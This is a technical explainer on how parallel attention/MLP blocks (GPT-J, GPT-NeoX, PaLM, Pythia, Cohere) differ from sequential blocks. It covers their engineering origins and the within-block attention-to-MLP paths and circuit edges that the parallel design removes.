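# Parallel attention and MLP blocks in GPT-J, PaLM and Pythia, and what they do to circuits

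## The two ways to build a transformer block

Nearly every large language model is a transformer, a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. An embedding step turns each token into a vector, a stack of blocks transforms those vectors, and an unembedding step turns the final vector at each position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Each block has an attention sublayer, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) sublayer, which processes the vector at each position separately.

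In most transformers, attention runs first and the MLP receives the result. In others, including GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B, PaLM and Pythia, attention and the MLP receive the same input, and the block adds their outputs together. Engineers made this change for speed, but it also removes the path from attention to the MLP within a block, which matters to anyone tracing how a model arrives at its answer.

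### The parts

Much of the vocabulary for describing a transformer's internals comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The paper starts with the residual stream, a vector at each token position that begins as the token's embedding. Every sublayer reads the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier sublayers. No sublayer overwrites it, although a later one can cancel an earlier contribution by adding its negative. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and 6,144 in GPT-NeoX-20B, which gives components room to use different directions without interfering with one another.

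An attention sublayer is a sum of attention heads, which work independently. From the stream at the current position a head computes a query, and from the stream at that position and each earlier one it computes a key and a value. The match between query and keys gives a set of weights that add up to one. The head then averages the values with those weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the product to the stream at the current position. In symbols, the output at position i is

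h(x)ᵢ = W_O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ

where A holds the weights, W_V produces the values and W_O is the output matrix. The head has in effect copied something from one place in the text to another. Where it copies from depends on queries and keys, and what it copies depends on W_V and W_O.

The MLP multiplies the stream by an input matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by an output matrix to return to the width of the stream. Its hidden layer is typically four times as wide as the stream. The MLP has no access to other positions, so any information it uses about the rest of the text must have come through attention heads. Elhage and colleagues had much less success understanding MLPs and left them out of most of their analysis. The choice between the two kinds of block does not arise in the attention-only models they studied.

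A sublayer applies layer normalisation to the stream before using it. This subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. The normalisation is applied to a copy, so it doesn't change the stream itself.

Composition means that one component reads what an earlier component wrote to the stream. The best-known example is the induction head, which continues repeated text. If "Mrs Dalloway" has occurred once and "Mrs" turns up again, the head raises the score of "Dalloway". It finds the token to copy by relying on an earlier head that has marked each token with the one before it. Elhage and colleagues found such heads only in models with at least two attention layers, as expected, since the marking has to be in the stream before the second head reads it.

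A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that accounts for a model's behaviour on some task. The induction head and its helper form a small circuit. The connections are called edges, and an edge from one component to another can exist only if the second reads the stream after the first has written to it. The order of reading and writing inside a block therefore determines which circuits are possible.

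### The two formulas

Write x for the residual stream as it enters a block and y for the stream as it leaves. The sequential block takes two steps:

x′ = x + Attn(LN₁(x))

y = x′ + MLP(LN₂(x′))

The parallel block takes one:

y = x + Attn(LN(x)) + MLP(LN(x))

To compare them, put the sequential block on a single line as well:

y = x + Attn(LN₁(x)) + MLP(LN₂(x + Attn(LN₁(x))))

Apart from the layer norms, the two blocks differ only in the MLP's input. In a sequential block, the MLP reads the residual stream after attention's output has been added, while in a parallel block it reads the stream as it was before attention ran.

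Suppose a head in block 10 copies the name of a city from early in a sentence to the last position. In a sequential model, the MLP in block 10 can use that name, for instance by adding the country to the stream. In a parallel model, the MLP in block 10 computes exactly what it would have computed without the head, so the first MLP that can use the name is in block 11. The direct route from a head to the MLP in the same block is the within-block step, which only sequential blocks have.

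Implementations usually compute an attention sublayer by stacking the heads' results into one long vector and multiplying it by one wide output matrix, and Elhage and colleagues show that this equals a sum over heads. In a parallel block, the MLP's hidden units can be added to the same vector and its output matrix placed beside the heads' output matrices, and the product is still a sum of separate contributions. In this sense the MLP becomes one more member of the group of heads. It takes the same input as they do, and none of them receives the others' outputs until the next block.

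Sonkar and Baraniuk (2023), in *Investigating the Role of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformers*, call the parallel design PAF and the sequential ("series") design SAF, where F stands for feed-forward network, another name for the MLP. The parallel design is also called "parallel layers", "parallel attention" or, in configuration files, "parallel residual". These names don't really refer to parallel hardware. Either design can run on one chip or on thousands, though the parallel one was originally introduced because of a problem with using many chips.

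### Where the parallel block came from

The design entered wide use with *GPT-J-6B* (Wang and Komatsuzaki, 2021), an open language model with six billion parameters. It had already appeared in *jax-sharded-transformer*, code that Ben Wang posted in March 2021 under the name kingoflolz (2021). In the post announcing GPT-J, Komatsuzaki listed it as one of two "minor architectural improvements" and gave its purpose as "decreased communication". GPT-J had no paper or other canonical published description, so *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) compared its own larger model, which has almost the same architecture as GPT-J, with GPT-3 instead.

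Engineers split a large model across several chips, which then have to communicate. Each chip holds some of the attention heads and some of the MLP's hidden units, along with a full copy of the residual stream. It can therefore compute only its own contribution to a sublayer's output. Each contribution is a full-width vector, and every chip needs the sum of these vectors before it can continue. An operation called an all-reduce computes the sum and returns it to every chip. This takes time, during which the chips may do no useful work.

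When a sequential block is split across devices, the MLP cannot start until an all-reduce has summed the devices' partial attention outputs. Layer normalisation and the MLP are nonlinear, so applying them to each partial output and summing afterwards would give a different result. The block therefore needs one all-reduce after attention and another after the MLP.

In a parallel block the MLP needs only x, which every device already has. Each device computes its share of attention and its share of the MLP and adds the two locally, and a single all-reduce then combines the sums across devices. This all-reduce is no bigger than either of the two it replaces, because adding two vectors doesn't change their width.

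Black and colleagues count one all-reduce in the forward pass and one in the backward pass for each addition to the residual stream. By that count, a sequential block needs four all-reduces per training step and a parallel block needs two. Across the 44 blocks of GPT-NeoX-20B, the parallel design reduces the total from 176 to 88.

Wang's early code shows the arrangement in miniature. Its test model has a stream of width 128 and spreads each block over eight devices. Every device holds one head of width 16 and 64 of the MLP's 512 hidden units. A single layer norm produces the input for everything, and the last line of the block adds the local attention output to the local MLP output before the only exchange between devices. (It is visibly a draft: it defines separate key and value matrices and then applies the query matrix three times.)

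A parallel block also allows some matrix multiplications to be combined. The query, key and value matrices and the MLP's input matrix all multiply the same normalised vector, so a programmer can stack the four into one matrix and do one large multiplication. Chips built for this kind of work usually handle one large multiplication more efficiently than several small ones. A sequential block allows this for queries, keys and values, but not for the MLP's input matrix, which multiplies a vector computed only after attention has run. Wang's draft keeps the four multiplications separate, so the parallel design allows fusing them but does not require it.

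Black and colleagues report that parallel blocks increased throughput by 15% in Mesh Transformer JAX, the codebase Wang wrote for GPT-J, with loss curves comparable to those of sequential blocks early in training. The gain varies with how long the chips spend communicating relative to computing, and on a single device there is no all-reduce between slices to save. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes only "a slight training speedup at large scales" and gives 20 billion parameters as its example. The GPT-J announcement reports a much larger improvement in efficiency, about 125% over the older GPT-Neo, but this figure cannot be credited to the parallel block because it compares two whole training setups.

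Google used the design in PaLM in 2022. Scotti and Carman, in *Towards Parallelising Pre-Trained Transformers*, trace the exploration of parallel layers at large scale to the PaLM family. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) then used the design in every model of *Pythia*, a research suite with eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They credit the technique to Wang and Komatsuzaki and cite GPT-NeoX-20B and PaLM as models that adopted it.

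The engineering argument hardly applies to most of the Pythia suite. Biderman and colleagues split only the two largest models across devices in the way described above, the 6.9-billion model over two and the 12-billion model over four. The other six sizes had no such all-reduce to save. The team also knew that common advice was against parallel blocks below about six billion parameters. They used parallel blocks anyway because they wanted every model in the suite to have the same design, and because the largest models of the time were increasingly built that way. The small Pythia models, which are convenient for interpretability work because of their size, therefore have a block designed for much larger models.

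Models with the parallel block also differ from GPT-2 in other ways. GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B and Pythia all encode token positions by rotating queries and keys, whereas GPT-2 learned a vector for each position. GPT-NeoX-20B and Pythia also follow Wang's scheme for initializing weights, which includes a factor of two in the initial scale of the MLP's output matrix. Black and colleagues explain this factor as compensation for the parallel layout. A difference between Pythia and GPT-2 may therefore come from these other changes rather than from the parallel block itself.

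### One layer norm or two

GPT-J normalises the stream once per block and gives the same normalised vector to both sublayers. Black and colleagues meant to do the same in GPT-NeoX-20B. Through an oversight in their code, each sublayer got a layer norm of its own:

y = x + Attn(LN₁(x)) + MLP(LN₂(x))

They noticed the mistake only when training was too far along to restart, and disclosed it in their paper. Later small-scale experiments showed no difference in performance.

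This formula has two norms, like the sequential one, and it is easy to take it for a sequential block at a glance. It isn't one. Both norms receive x. Write x̂ for the stream after subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Then

LN₁(x) = g₁ ⊙ x̂ + b₁

LN₂(x) = g₂ ⊙ x̂ + b₂

where g₁ and g₂ are the learned scales, b₁ and b₂ the learned offsets, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The vector x̂ is the same in both lines. Attention and the MLP see it through different scales, somewhat like one photograph under two colour filters, and neither scale depends on anything that attention has just computed. In a sequential block the second norm would receive x′, which already contains attention's output, and even the mean and standard deviation would be different.

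The extra norm adds almost nothing to what the block can compute. The MLP multiplies its normalised input by a matrix W, and

W(g₂ ⊙ x̂ + b₂) = (W diag(g₂)) x̂ + W b₂

so the scale can move into the matrix and the offset into the bias that follows it. Elhage and colleagues use this folding to simplify their own analysis. After folding, both sublayers of a GPT-NeoX block take exactly the same input x̂, provided their input layers have biases to absorb the offsets. Folding also makes it possible again to stack all the input matrices into one. Training could still go differently with two norms than with one, since gradient descent adjusts scales and matrices separately, but a null result in the small-scale experiments is about what one would expect.

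Pythia also has two norms. Biderman and colleagues trained it with the GPT-NeoX code, and their published configuration turns on the GPT-J style of block but has no setting that ties the norms together. NVIDIA's *GPT-NeoX / Pythia* page lists the suite under the same model class as GPT-NeoX-20B, and an implementation of that class in EasyDeL, a JAX library, has two separate norms. In documentation from the chip maker Cerebras, untied norms are off for GPT-J and on for NeoX.

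In EasyDeL's code, the norm before the MLP is named `post_attention_layernorm`, which can mislead anyone working with Pythia's internals. The name is accurate in the sequential branch, but in the parallel branch the norm receives the residual stream as it entered the block, before attention has added anything to it.

Both branches use the same weights, and the setting `use_parallel_residual` chooses between them. Hugging Face's version of the class has the same setting and turns it on by default. At least one published model in the GPT-NeoX class turns it off and is therefore sequential, so you can't tell which block a model has from the class name alone. Because the weights have identical shapes either way, loading a model with the wrong setting might not produce an error message, but the model would compute a different function.

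### Which models use which block

The sequential block is the original design and still the usual one. GPT-2, GPT-3 and Meta's OPT models, which Biderman and colleagues compared Pythia with, all use it. It is also standard in the major open-weight families, including Llama, Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma, at least through their 2025 releases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published the block layout of their leading closed models, so we can't tell which design those models use.

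Cohere, a company that builds language models for businesses, is the clearest user of parallel blocks among current developers. Its Command R (2024) and Command A (2025) models both have them. Zhang, Gritsch and colleagues gave reasons for the design in Cohere research from the same period, *BAM! Just Like That* (2024). They started from parallel models with 590 million and 2 billion parameters and merged specialised copies of them into larger mixtures of experts, in which a small routing network sets how much each of several alternative sublayers contributes for a given token. They chose the parallel design for its throughput. It slightly reduces quality at small scale but, they write, not at larger scale.

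They also had a newer reason to use parallel blocks. Each block in their models has several attention sublayers as well as several MLPs, and every token passes through all the attention sublayers, which takes a lot of computation. Parallel blocks can run this extra attention work at the same time as the MLPs, which usually take up the larger share of the computation, so part of the attention work adds no running time.

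## What disappears from the path expansion

Path expansion rewrites a network's output as a sum with one term for each route from the input tokens to the logits. Elhage and colleagues developed it for attention-only models, where it is simplest. With some extra care, it also works for blocks with an MLP. In that case, the parallel block lacks one term that the sequential block has.

### Attention alone

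Take a model with an embedding W_E, one attention sublayer and an unembedding W_U, and ignore layer norms and biases for now. Write A for everything the attention sublayer does to the stream, summed over its heads. (In the previous section the letter stood for the attention weights only.) The logits are

W_U (I + A) W_E = W_U W_E + W_U A W_E

where I is the identity, the route that skips the sublayer and stays on the residual stream. The term W_U W_E never passes through a head, so it can use only the current token. It tends to store simple pairings, such as "Barack" being followed by "Obama". The other term splits into one piece per head, and through each piece an earlier token can raise or lower the scores of possible next tokens.

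Multiplying out the brackets requires A to be linear, meaning that its output for a sum of vectors must equal the sum of its outputs for each vector. A head isn't linear, because the stream determines both what the head copies and where it copies from. Elhage and colleagues get around this by imagining two runs of the model. They record every head's attention weights on the first run, then make the heads use those weights on the second instead of computing new ones from the queries and keys. A head with frozen weights only averages vectors and multiplies them by matrices, and both operations are linear.

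With two attention sublayers the expansion gains a new kind of term:

W_U (I + A₂)(I + A₁) W_E = W_U (I + A₁ + A₂ + A₂A₁) W_E

In A₂A₁, a head in the second sublayer copies something that a head in the first has already copied. The pair behaves like a single head, which could, for example, attend to the subject of the previous clause. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) had derived the same sum earlier that year in *Attention is not all you need*, while studying how attention behaves without MLPs.

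An induction head finds the token to copy because an earlier head has changed its keys. When the attention weights are frozen, that influence is already built into A₂, so the expansion accounts for the logits only given those weights. Accounting for the weights themselves requires a separate expansion through the queries and keys.

### The missing term

MLPs use a nonlinear function, often the GeLU, and for this reason Elhage and colleagues did not expand through them as they did through attention. The sum can still be made exact for one particular input by recording more from the run:

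- For each layer norm, record the standard deviation it divided by. Its other steps are linear apart from the offset, which acts as a bias.
- For each hidden unit of the MLP, record the ratio of its output to its input. A ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, has a ratio of one or zero. A GeLU is a smoother version that multiplies its input by a factor between zero and one.
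- For biases, add an entry to the stream that always equals one. A bias is then an ordinary weight on that entry.

With all of this frozen, the MLP acts on the stream at each position as a matrix. Write M for it. A sequential block becomes

(I + M)(I + A) = I + A + M + MA

and a parallel block becomes

I + A + M

The term MA represents the path from attention to the MLP within the same block. Since A is a sum over heads, MA has one term per head, so a parallel block with 12 heads lacks 12 paths that a sequential one would have. Neither kind of block has an AM term, because attention never receives the output of its own block's MLP.

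The same loss is visible in the inputs to individual hidden units. Elhage and colleagues expanded these for a one-layer model with an MLP. They got one set of weights for the current token and another set for each head, applied to whatever tokens that head attends to. For a block at any depth, leaving out layer norm, the inputs to the hidden units are

W_in x + Σₕ W_in h(x)

where W_in is the MLP's input matrix and the sum runs over the heads in the block. A parallel block keeps only W_in x, which still includes whatever heads in earlier blocks wrote to the stream.

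The frozen sum is exact, but only for the input that supplied the recorded values. If someone removed attention's output, the hidden units and the layer norm would respond, and the frozen M would be wrong. To see what the real MLP gains by reading attention's output, write a for that output and compare the MLP with and without it:

δ = MLP(LN(x + a)) − MLP(LN(x))

When a is small compared with x, a first-order approximation is

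δ ≈ J_MLP J_LN a

where J_LN is the matrix of partial derivatives of the layer norm at x, and J_MLP is the same for the MLP at LN(x). Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, derived the general form of this term. They expanded a stack of residual sublayers F₁, F₂ and so on, and found a term F′ⱼ(z)Fᵢ(z) for every pair in which i comes before j. The derivative of the later sublayer multiplies the output of the earlier one. In a sequential model, attention and the MLP of one block form such a pair. In a parallel model the two together make a single F, so that pair does not occur.

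The layer norm's derivative can be written out. With d for the width of the stream, σ for the standard deviation of x, g for the learned scale and x̂ for the normalised stream before scaling,

J_LN = (1/σ) diag(g) (I − 11ᵀ/d − x̂x̂ᵀ/d)

where 1 in 11ᵀ is a vector of ones. The two subtracted matrices remove any part of a that moves all entries equally, along with any part that points the same way as x̂. If attention merely lengthens the stream vector without turning it, the MLP barely notices. The factor 1/σ also means that a given attention output matters less to the MLP when the stream is already large.

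### A neuron that detects a conjunction

Suppose a hidden unit computes ReLU(x + a − 1.5), with no layer norm. The input x is 1 if the current token has some property and 0 otherwise. The input a is 1 if a head has copied a second property from an earlier token and 0 otherwise.

| Current token (x) | Attended token (a) | Sequential: ReLU(x + a − 1.5) | Parallel: ReLU(x − 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
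| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

In a sequential block the unit is active only when both properties are present, but in a parallel block it receives only x and stays at zero. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 wouldn't help, because the unit would then be active whenever the current token had its property, regardless of the head's output.

The first-order formula predicts δ = 0 here, but the true value is 0.5. Without attention's output, the input to the ReLU is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, where the slope is zero. The frozen expansion of the sequential block instead gives a contribution of 1 through MA. With both properties present, the unit is on, so its recorded ratio is one and its output is 1 from x, plus 1 from a, minus 1.5. Deleting the MA contribution from this sum leaves −0.5, which a ReLU can't output because its output is never negative.

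The exact δ is a multiplied by the average slope as the input moves from x to x + a:

δ = ∫₀¹ F′(x + ta) a dt

F is the layer norm followed by the MLP, or in this example the ReLU unit alone. The slope is zero for the first half of the way and one for the second half, so it averages 0.5. Linear approximations to the missing step can therefore be badly wrong when the MLP combines attention's output with the current token, which is the kind of use one would want to find.

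A parallel block can still respond to some combinations of tokens, because a head's attention weights depend on both the current token and the earlier one. But what the head writes depends only on the token it attends to. Elhage and colleagues describe a head that raises "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at". The same head must also raise "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at". An MLP that reads both the head's output and the current token could learn to correct these errors, but in a parallel model that MLP would have to be in a later block.

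### Counting the paths

If each sublayer is treated as one unit, a path through a sequential block can skip both sublayers, use only attention, use only the MLP, or use attention and then the MLP. A path through a parallel block has only the first three options. A model with L blocks therefore has 4^L paths if the blocks are sequential and 3^L if they are parallel. With 12 blocks, the depth of the smallest GPT-2, the totals are 16,777,216 and 531,441, a ratio of about 32 to one.

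Counting the H heads separately widens the gap. A sequential block has H + 1 choices at attention (one of the heads, or none) and two at the MLP, for a total of (2(H + 1))^L paths through L blocks. A parallel block has H + 2 choices (one of the heads, the MLP, or neither), for a total of (H + 2)^L. With 12 blocks of 12 heads, the sequential model has about 1,700 times as many paths.

Dong and colleagues count C(L, k)·H^k paths through k heads in an attention-only model with L layers and H heads per layer, where C(L, k) is the number of ways to choose k layers out of L. A parallel transformer has C(L, k)·(H + 1)^k such paths, because the MLP counts as one more head in each block.

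Paths in a parallel model are also shorter. With L blocks, the longest path goes through L sublayers, compared with 2L in a sequential model, and the mean path length is 2L/3 sublayers, compared with L. With 12 blocks, the longest path has 12 sublayers in the parallel model and 24 in the sequential model, and the means are 8 and 12. About 42% of the sequential model's paths are longer than any path in the parallel model.

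The loss falls very unevenly on short and long paths. For 12 blocks, with each sublayer as one unit:

| Sublayers on the path | Sequential | Parallel | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 0% |
| 2 | 276 | 264 | 4% |
| 3 | 2,024 | 1,760 | 13% |
| 6 | 134,596 | 59,136 | 56% |
| 12 | 2,704,156 | 4,096 | 99.8% |
| 24 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

Among paths of length two, the parallel model lacks only the 12 that go from attention to the MLP of the same block. The large difference in the totals comes from longer paths that contain at least one of these steps. How much the parallel model loses therefore depends on how much the longer paths contribute.

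### Path counts and importance

A path count depends partly on the counting method. In the sequential model with 12 blocks of 12 heads, counting heads separately raises the mean path length from 12 to about 17 without any change to the network. Counting also gives a path with almost no effect on the output the same weight as one with a large effect.

The best-known evidence that paths differ greatly in importance comes from *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016). The paper studies ResNets, image-recognition networks whose modules add their outputs to a running sum, much as transformer sublayers do. A ResNet with n modules has 2ⁿ paths, since each path enters or skips each module. The paper proposes that these paths behave like an ensemble, a group of separate models whose predictions are combined.

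They tested the idea by deleting modules from a trained 54-module network. Deleting any one module removes half the paths, yet for most modules this did not noticeably change the error. Deleting any layer of VGG, an older design with a single path, reduced accuracy to chance. When they deleted more modules or shuffled their order, the error rose gradually, as expected when an ensemble loses members.

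Veit and colleagues also measured how much of the gradient travels along paths of each length. After an ordinary forward pass, they sent the gradient back through a random choice of k modules and around all the others. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially as k grew. Most paths in this network go through 19 to 35 modules, but almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 modules, which make up 0.45% of all paths. To check that the long paths were unnecessary, they trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen modules active for each batch of images. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the full network, and the difference was not statistically significant.

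If transformers are similar, the parallel block loses mostly paths that matter little. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) tested image networks that come even closer to the parallel design, with several residual functions side by side in each block, all reading the same input. With ten functions per block, a 14-layer network reached an error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Two versions of a 110-layer ResNet with the same number of parameters had errors of 6.61% and 6.37%. With 23 functions per block and only 8 layers, the error rose to 7.37%. Networks can evidently run many of their functions in parallel instead of in sequence before accuracy drops much, at least on this task. However, the functions in those blocks were all of one kind, whereas attention and the MLP do different work.

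*Wider or Deeper* (Wu, Shen and van den Hengel, 2016) disputes the ensemble reading because a nonlinear module's response to a sum is not the sum of its responses to the parts. If f₂ takes y + f₁(y) as input, its output can't be split into a path through f₁ and a path that skips it. By the paper's count, two modules give three terms rather than four, and the number of terms grows linearly with depth.

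The objection applies directly to transformer blocks. Over L blocks, each design has 2L + 1 terms, one for the embedding and one for each sublayer's output. By this count, the parallel block loses no paths.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, agree that the exponential sum is exact only for linear networks. They add that gradients do split into exponentially many routes, and Veit and colleagues had measured gradients. The gradient through a sequential block is a product, (I + J_M)(I + J_A), where J_A and J_M are the derivatives of the two sublayers, each including its layer norm. Through a parallel block it is I + J_A + J_M. With nothing frozen, L sequential blocks therefore have 4^L gradient routes, and L parallel blocks have 3^L. These include routes through queries and keys, because J_A covers changes in the attention weights.

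For the forward pass, Chen and colleagues approximate the exponential sum and keep track of the remainder. For attention followed by an MLP, for example, they expand the MLP separately around x and around a, take a weighted combination, and put the rest into the remainder. In some of their experiments, the approximation's logits pointed in nearly the same direction as the model's own. But the remainder need not be small. The unit in the example above gives zero for x = 1 alone and zero for a = 1 alone, so its entire output of 0.5 would be in the remainder.

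The deletion results have another explanation. In *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) propose that neighbouring modules refine the same estimate in small steps, so losing one leaves the estimate a little rougher. This would explain how a module can work inside many different subnetworks even though its input changes from one to the next. In a 50-layer ResNet, they compared the features after each block with those at the end of the block's stage, a run of blocks of equal width. In three of the four stages, the average difference was close to zero, and its spread shrank from block to block. On this account, a network can survive deletions even if its modules depend on one another. It would also help explain how a parallel model can work, since an MLP that receives attention's output one block late can still contribute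 to the same estimate.

Evidence from transformers is more limited. Dong and colleagues trained attention networks with six layers and two or three heads per layer on three small tasks, then made predictions from random samples of paths of a given length. Paths through a single head reached accuracies above 0.8 in memorising labels, 0.6 in sorting letters and 0.65 in finding the outer points of a set. Long paths did little better than guessing, but a long path that mainly corrects the output of shorter ones would also do poorly when tested alone. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem in a two-layer attention-only model by measuring how much the loss improved when they added the two-head terms to the other terms. The improvement was small, though they thought such terms might matter more in larger models.

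For large language models, *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that the part of the loss due to limited depth falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. The paper attributes this to layers averaging out one another's errors, and cites transformers' robustness to deleted and reordered layers as consistent evidence. It also describes a limit to the averaging, since predicting a factual statement needs two groups of layers with different functions, though averaging can happen within each group. A path from one group to the other could be essential even if most paths within a group are interchangeable.

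The newest challenge to the ensemble reading is based on interactions rather than paths. In *Do ResNets Route?*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) switched the modules of trained ResNets on and off in every combination, 256 for a network with 8 modules and 65,536 for one with 16. They first added up the outputs of all these partial networks, and the total was nothing like the full network's output. This is weak evidence against Veit and colleagues, because each partial network contains many paths and the sum counts them repeatedly. The sum would not match the full output even for a linear network.

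Their other calculation, which is more informative, isolates the effect that appears only when every module in a set is on, by subtracting the effects of all the smaller subsets. In a linear network, this would give exactly the contribution of one path. In the two ResNets, the squared effects were concentrated in sets of five modules out of 8 and ten out of 16, so the modules interact heavily. Part of this concentration arises because there are more sets of intermediate size. With 8 modules, for example, there are 56 sets of five but only 8 sets of one. The calculation also relies on running the ResNets with most of their modules switched off, which never happened in training.

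The same subtraction works on a single transformer block. Treat attention and the MLP as two switches, and take the stream leaving the block as the output. In a sequential block, the effect that appears only when both are on is

[x + a + MLP(LN(x + a))] − [x + a] − [x + MLP(LN(x))] + x = MLP(LN(x + a)) − MLP(LN(x))

which is δ, with no linear approximation and nothing frozen. In a parallel block it is zero whatever the weights, so any interaction between a block's attention and its MLP has to arise in later blocks or in the final layer norm.

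## Which connections are lost and how many blocks a computation needs

Since each component is either a head or an MLP, a circuit can contain four kinds of edge. All four exist between different blocks in both designs, because the stream entering a block contains everything that earlier blocks wrote. Within a single block, only one kind is possible, and only in the sequential design:

| Edge | Same block, sequential | Same block, parallel | Earlier block to later block |
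|---|---|---|---|
| Head to head | no | no | yes |
| Head to MLP | yes | no | yes |
| MLP to head | no | no | yes |
| MLP to MLP | no | no | yes |

The edges from the embedding and to the logits are also the same in both designs. Every component receives the embedding as input, and the logits depend directly on every component's output.

### Composition between heads

Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an attention head can use an earlier head's output. In query composition, the output changes the later head's queries, and in key composition, it changes the keys those queries are matched against. Both affect where the later head attends. In value composition, the output is part of what the later head copies.

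Query, key and value composition all connect heads in different blocks. Heads in the same block read the same residual stream in both the sequential and parallel designs, so they never compose with one another, and the parallel design removes none of these connections. For example, key composition links an induction head to a previous-token head in an earlier block, so two blocks are enough for this pair in either design.

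Composition from one head to another through an MLP takes one more block in a parallel model than in a sequential one. For example, a head in block 10 might copy a city's name, an MLP might then add the country, and a later head might use the country in its queries. That later head can be in block 11 of a sequential model but no earlier than block 12 of a parallel one.

One way to look for composition is to multiply weight matrices. Elhage and colleagues call the product of one layer's output weights and a later layer's input weights "virtual weights", which describe how strongly the later layer reads what the earlier one wrote. For a head and an MLP, the product is W_in W_O W_V. They score composition between heads by the size of such a product relative to the sizes of its factors. The matrix dimensions also match for a head and an MLP in the same parallel block, so the score is easy to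 compute, but the model has no such connection.

### Counting the edges

The number of edges depends on what counts as a node. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) uses whole attention and MLP sublayers as nodes, and notes that a finer graph is also possible.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, start with a coarse graph of a sequential transformer with two blocks. It has one node for the embedding, one for each of the four sublayers and one for the final readout. Each node reads all the earlier ones, which gives

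1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15

edges. If the blocks were parallel, each MLP would read only what the attention sublayer beside it reads, and the sum would be

1 + 1 + 3 + 3 + 5 = 13.

The two missing edges are the two within-block steps.

Their finer graph gives queries and keys their own nodes and splits the second attention sublayer's output into three parts, according to the earlier component each came from. This graph has 23 edges, and a parallel version would have 19, because the first MLP would lose one input and the second would lose three.

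A model the size of GPT-2 small has 12 blocks, each with 12 heads and an MLP. Only the embedding has written to the stream before the first block, and each block then adds 13 sources, so successive blocks start with 1, 14, 27 and so on up to 144 sources. These numbers add up to 870. If queries, keys and values count as separate inputs, a block has 36 head inputs, and each reads every source available at the start of the block.

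| Edges into | Sequential | Parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values | 36 × 870 = 31,320 | 36 × 870 = 31,320 |
| MLPs | 870 + 144 = 1,014 | 870 |
| Logits | 1 + 12 × 13 = 157 | 157 |
| Total | 32,491 | 32,347 |

The difference is 144 edges, one for each head, or 0.44% of the total. With L blocks of H heads, the difference is always L × H.

These sums agree with the count in *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which gives 2,041 edges for the complete head-level graph of GPT-2 small. That figure equals 870 + 1,014 + 157, the total above with one attention input per block instead of 36. The same 144 edges would be 7.1% of that graph, so the percentage depends as much on how edges are counted as on the network.

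If queries, keys and values are counted as separate inputs, the share of edges lost is roughly 2/(3LH), where L is the number of blocks and H is the number of heads per block, so it shrinks as models grow. GPT-NeoX-20B has 44 blocks of 64 heads. A sequential model of that shape would have about 11.9 million edges, and the parallel one lacks 2,816 of them, or 0.02%.

Some researchers also give each component a separate node at every token position. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025), this gives the graph of GPT-2 small about 593,000 edges on average for one set of prompts. The edges from attention heads to the MLP in the same block never cross between positions, so a parallel version of this graph would have 144 fewer edges per position.

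### Few edges, most paths

With 12 blocks of 12 heads, the sequential model has about 1,700 times as many paths as the parallel one. Removing 0.44% of the edges therefore removes 99.9% of the paths. (If a head's three inputs count as one, the edges removed are 1.2% of the total.)

Most edges in the graph bypass several blocks, and few paths use any particular one of these long edges, because a path that does must skip everything in between. A sequential block with 12 heads has 26 routes through it, and each within-block edge is on one of them, so it lies on one path in 26. An edge from a head to the MLP one block later lies on one path in 676, and each additional block of distance divides that share by 26.

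Neither percentage measures how much a model loses on a task. Circuits are small compared with the whole graph, so even 144 edges could include all the important ones. In *Circuit Condensation*, a circuit for identifying the indirect object of a sentence had 256 edges in the original GPT-2 small and 58 after further training designed to concentrate it, with 95% accuracy in both cases. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) lists 262 edges for a circuit that completes a range of years with a later year. The edges absent from a parallel model could all lie outside such a circuit, or they could include one that the circuit needs to work.

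### How many blocks a chain needs

The number of blocks a computation needs depends on how many of its steps must happen one after another. A chain is a series of sublayers in which each one uses the output of the one before. In a parallel model, each sublayer in a chain must be in a later block than the one before it, so a chain of n sublayers needs n blocks.

In a sequential model, an MLP can be in the same block as the attention sublayer it follows. Every other step has to move to a new block. If an MLP directly follows attention m times in the chain, then

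parallel blocks = n

sequential blocks = n − m.

| Chain | n | m | Sequential blocks | Parallel blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention → attention | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| MLP → attention | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Attention → MLP | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Attention → attention → MLP | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Attention → MLP → attention → MLP | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Effective depth, in this sense, is the length of the longest chain of sublayers a model can complete. Twelve sequential blocks can complete a chain of at most 24, and only if it alternates between attention and MLPs, starting with attention. If the chain contains only attention or only MLPs, they can complete 12, which is also the limit for 12 parallel blocks with any mixture.

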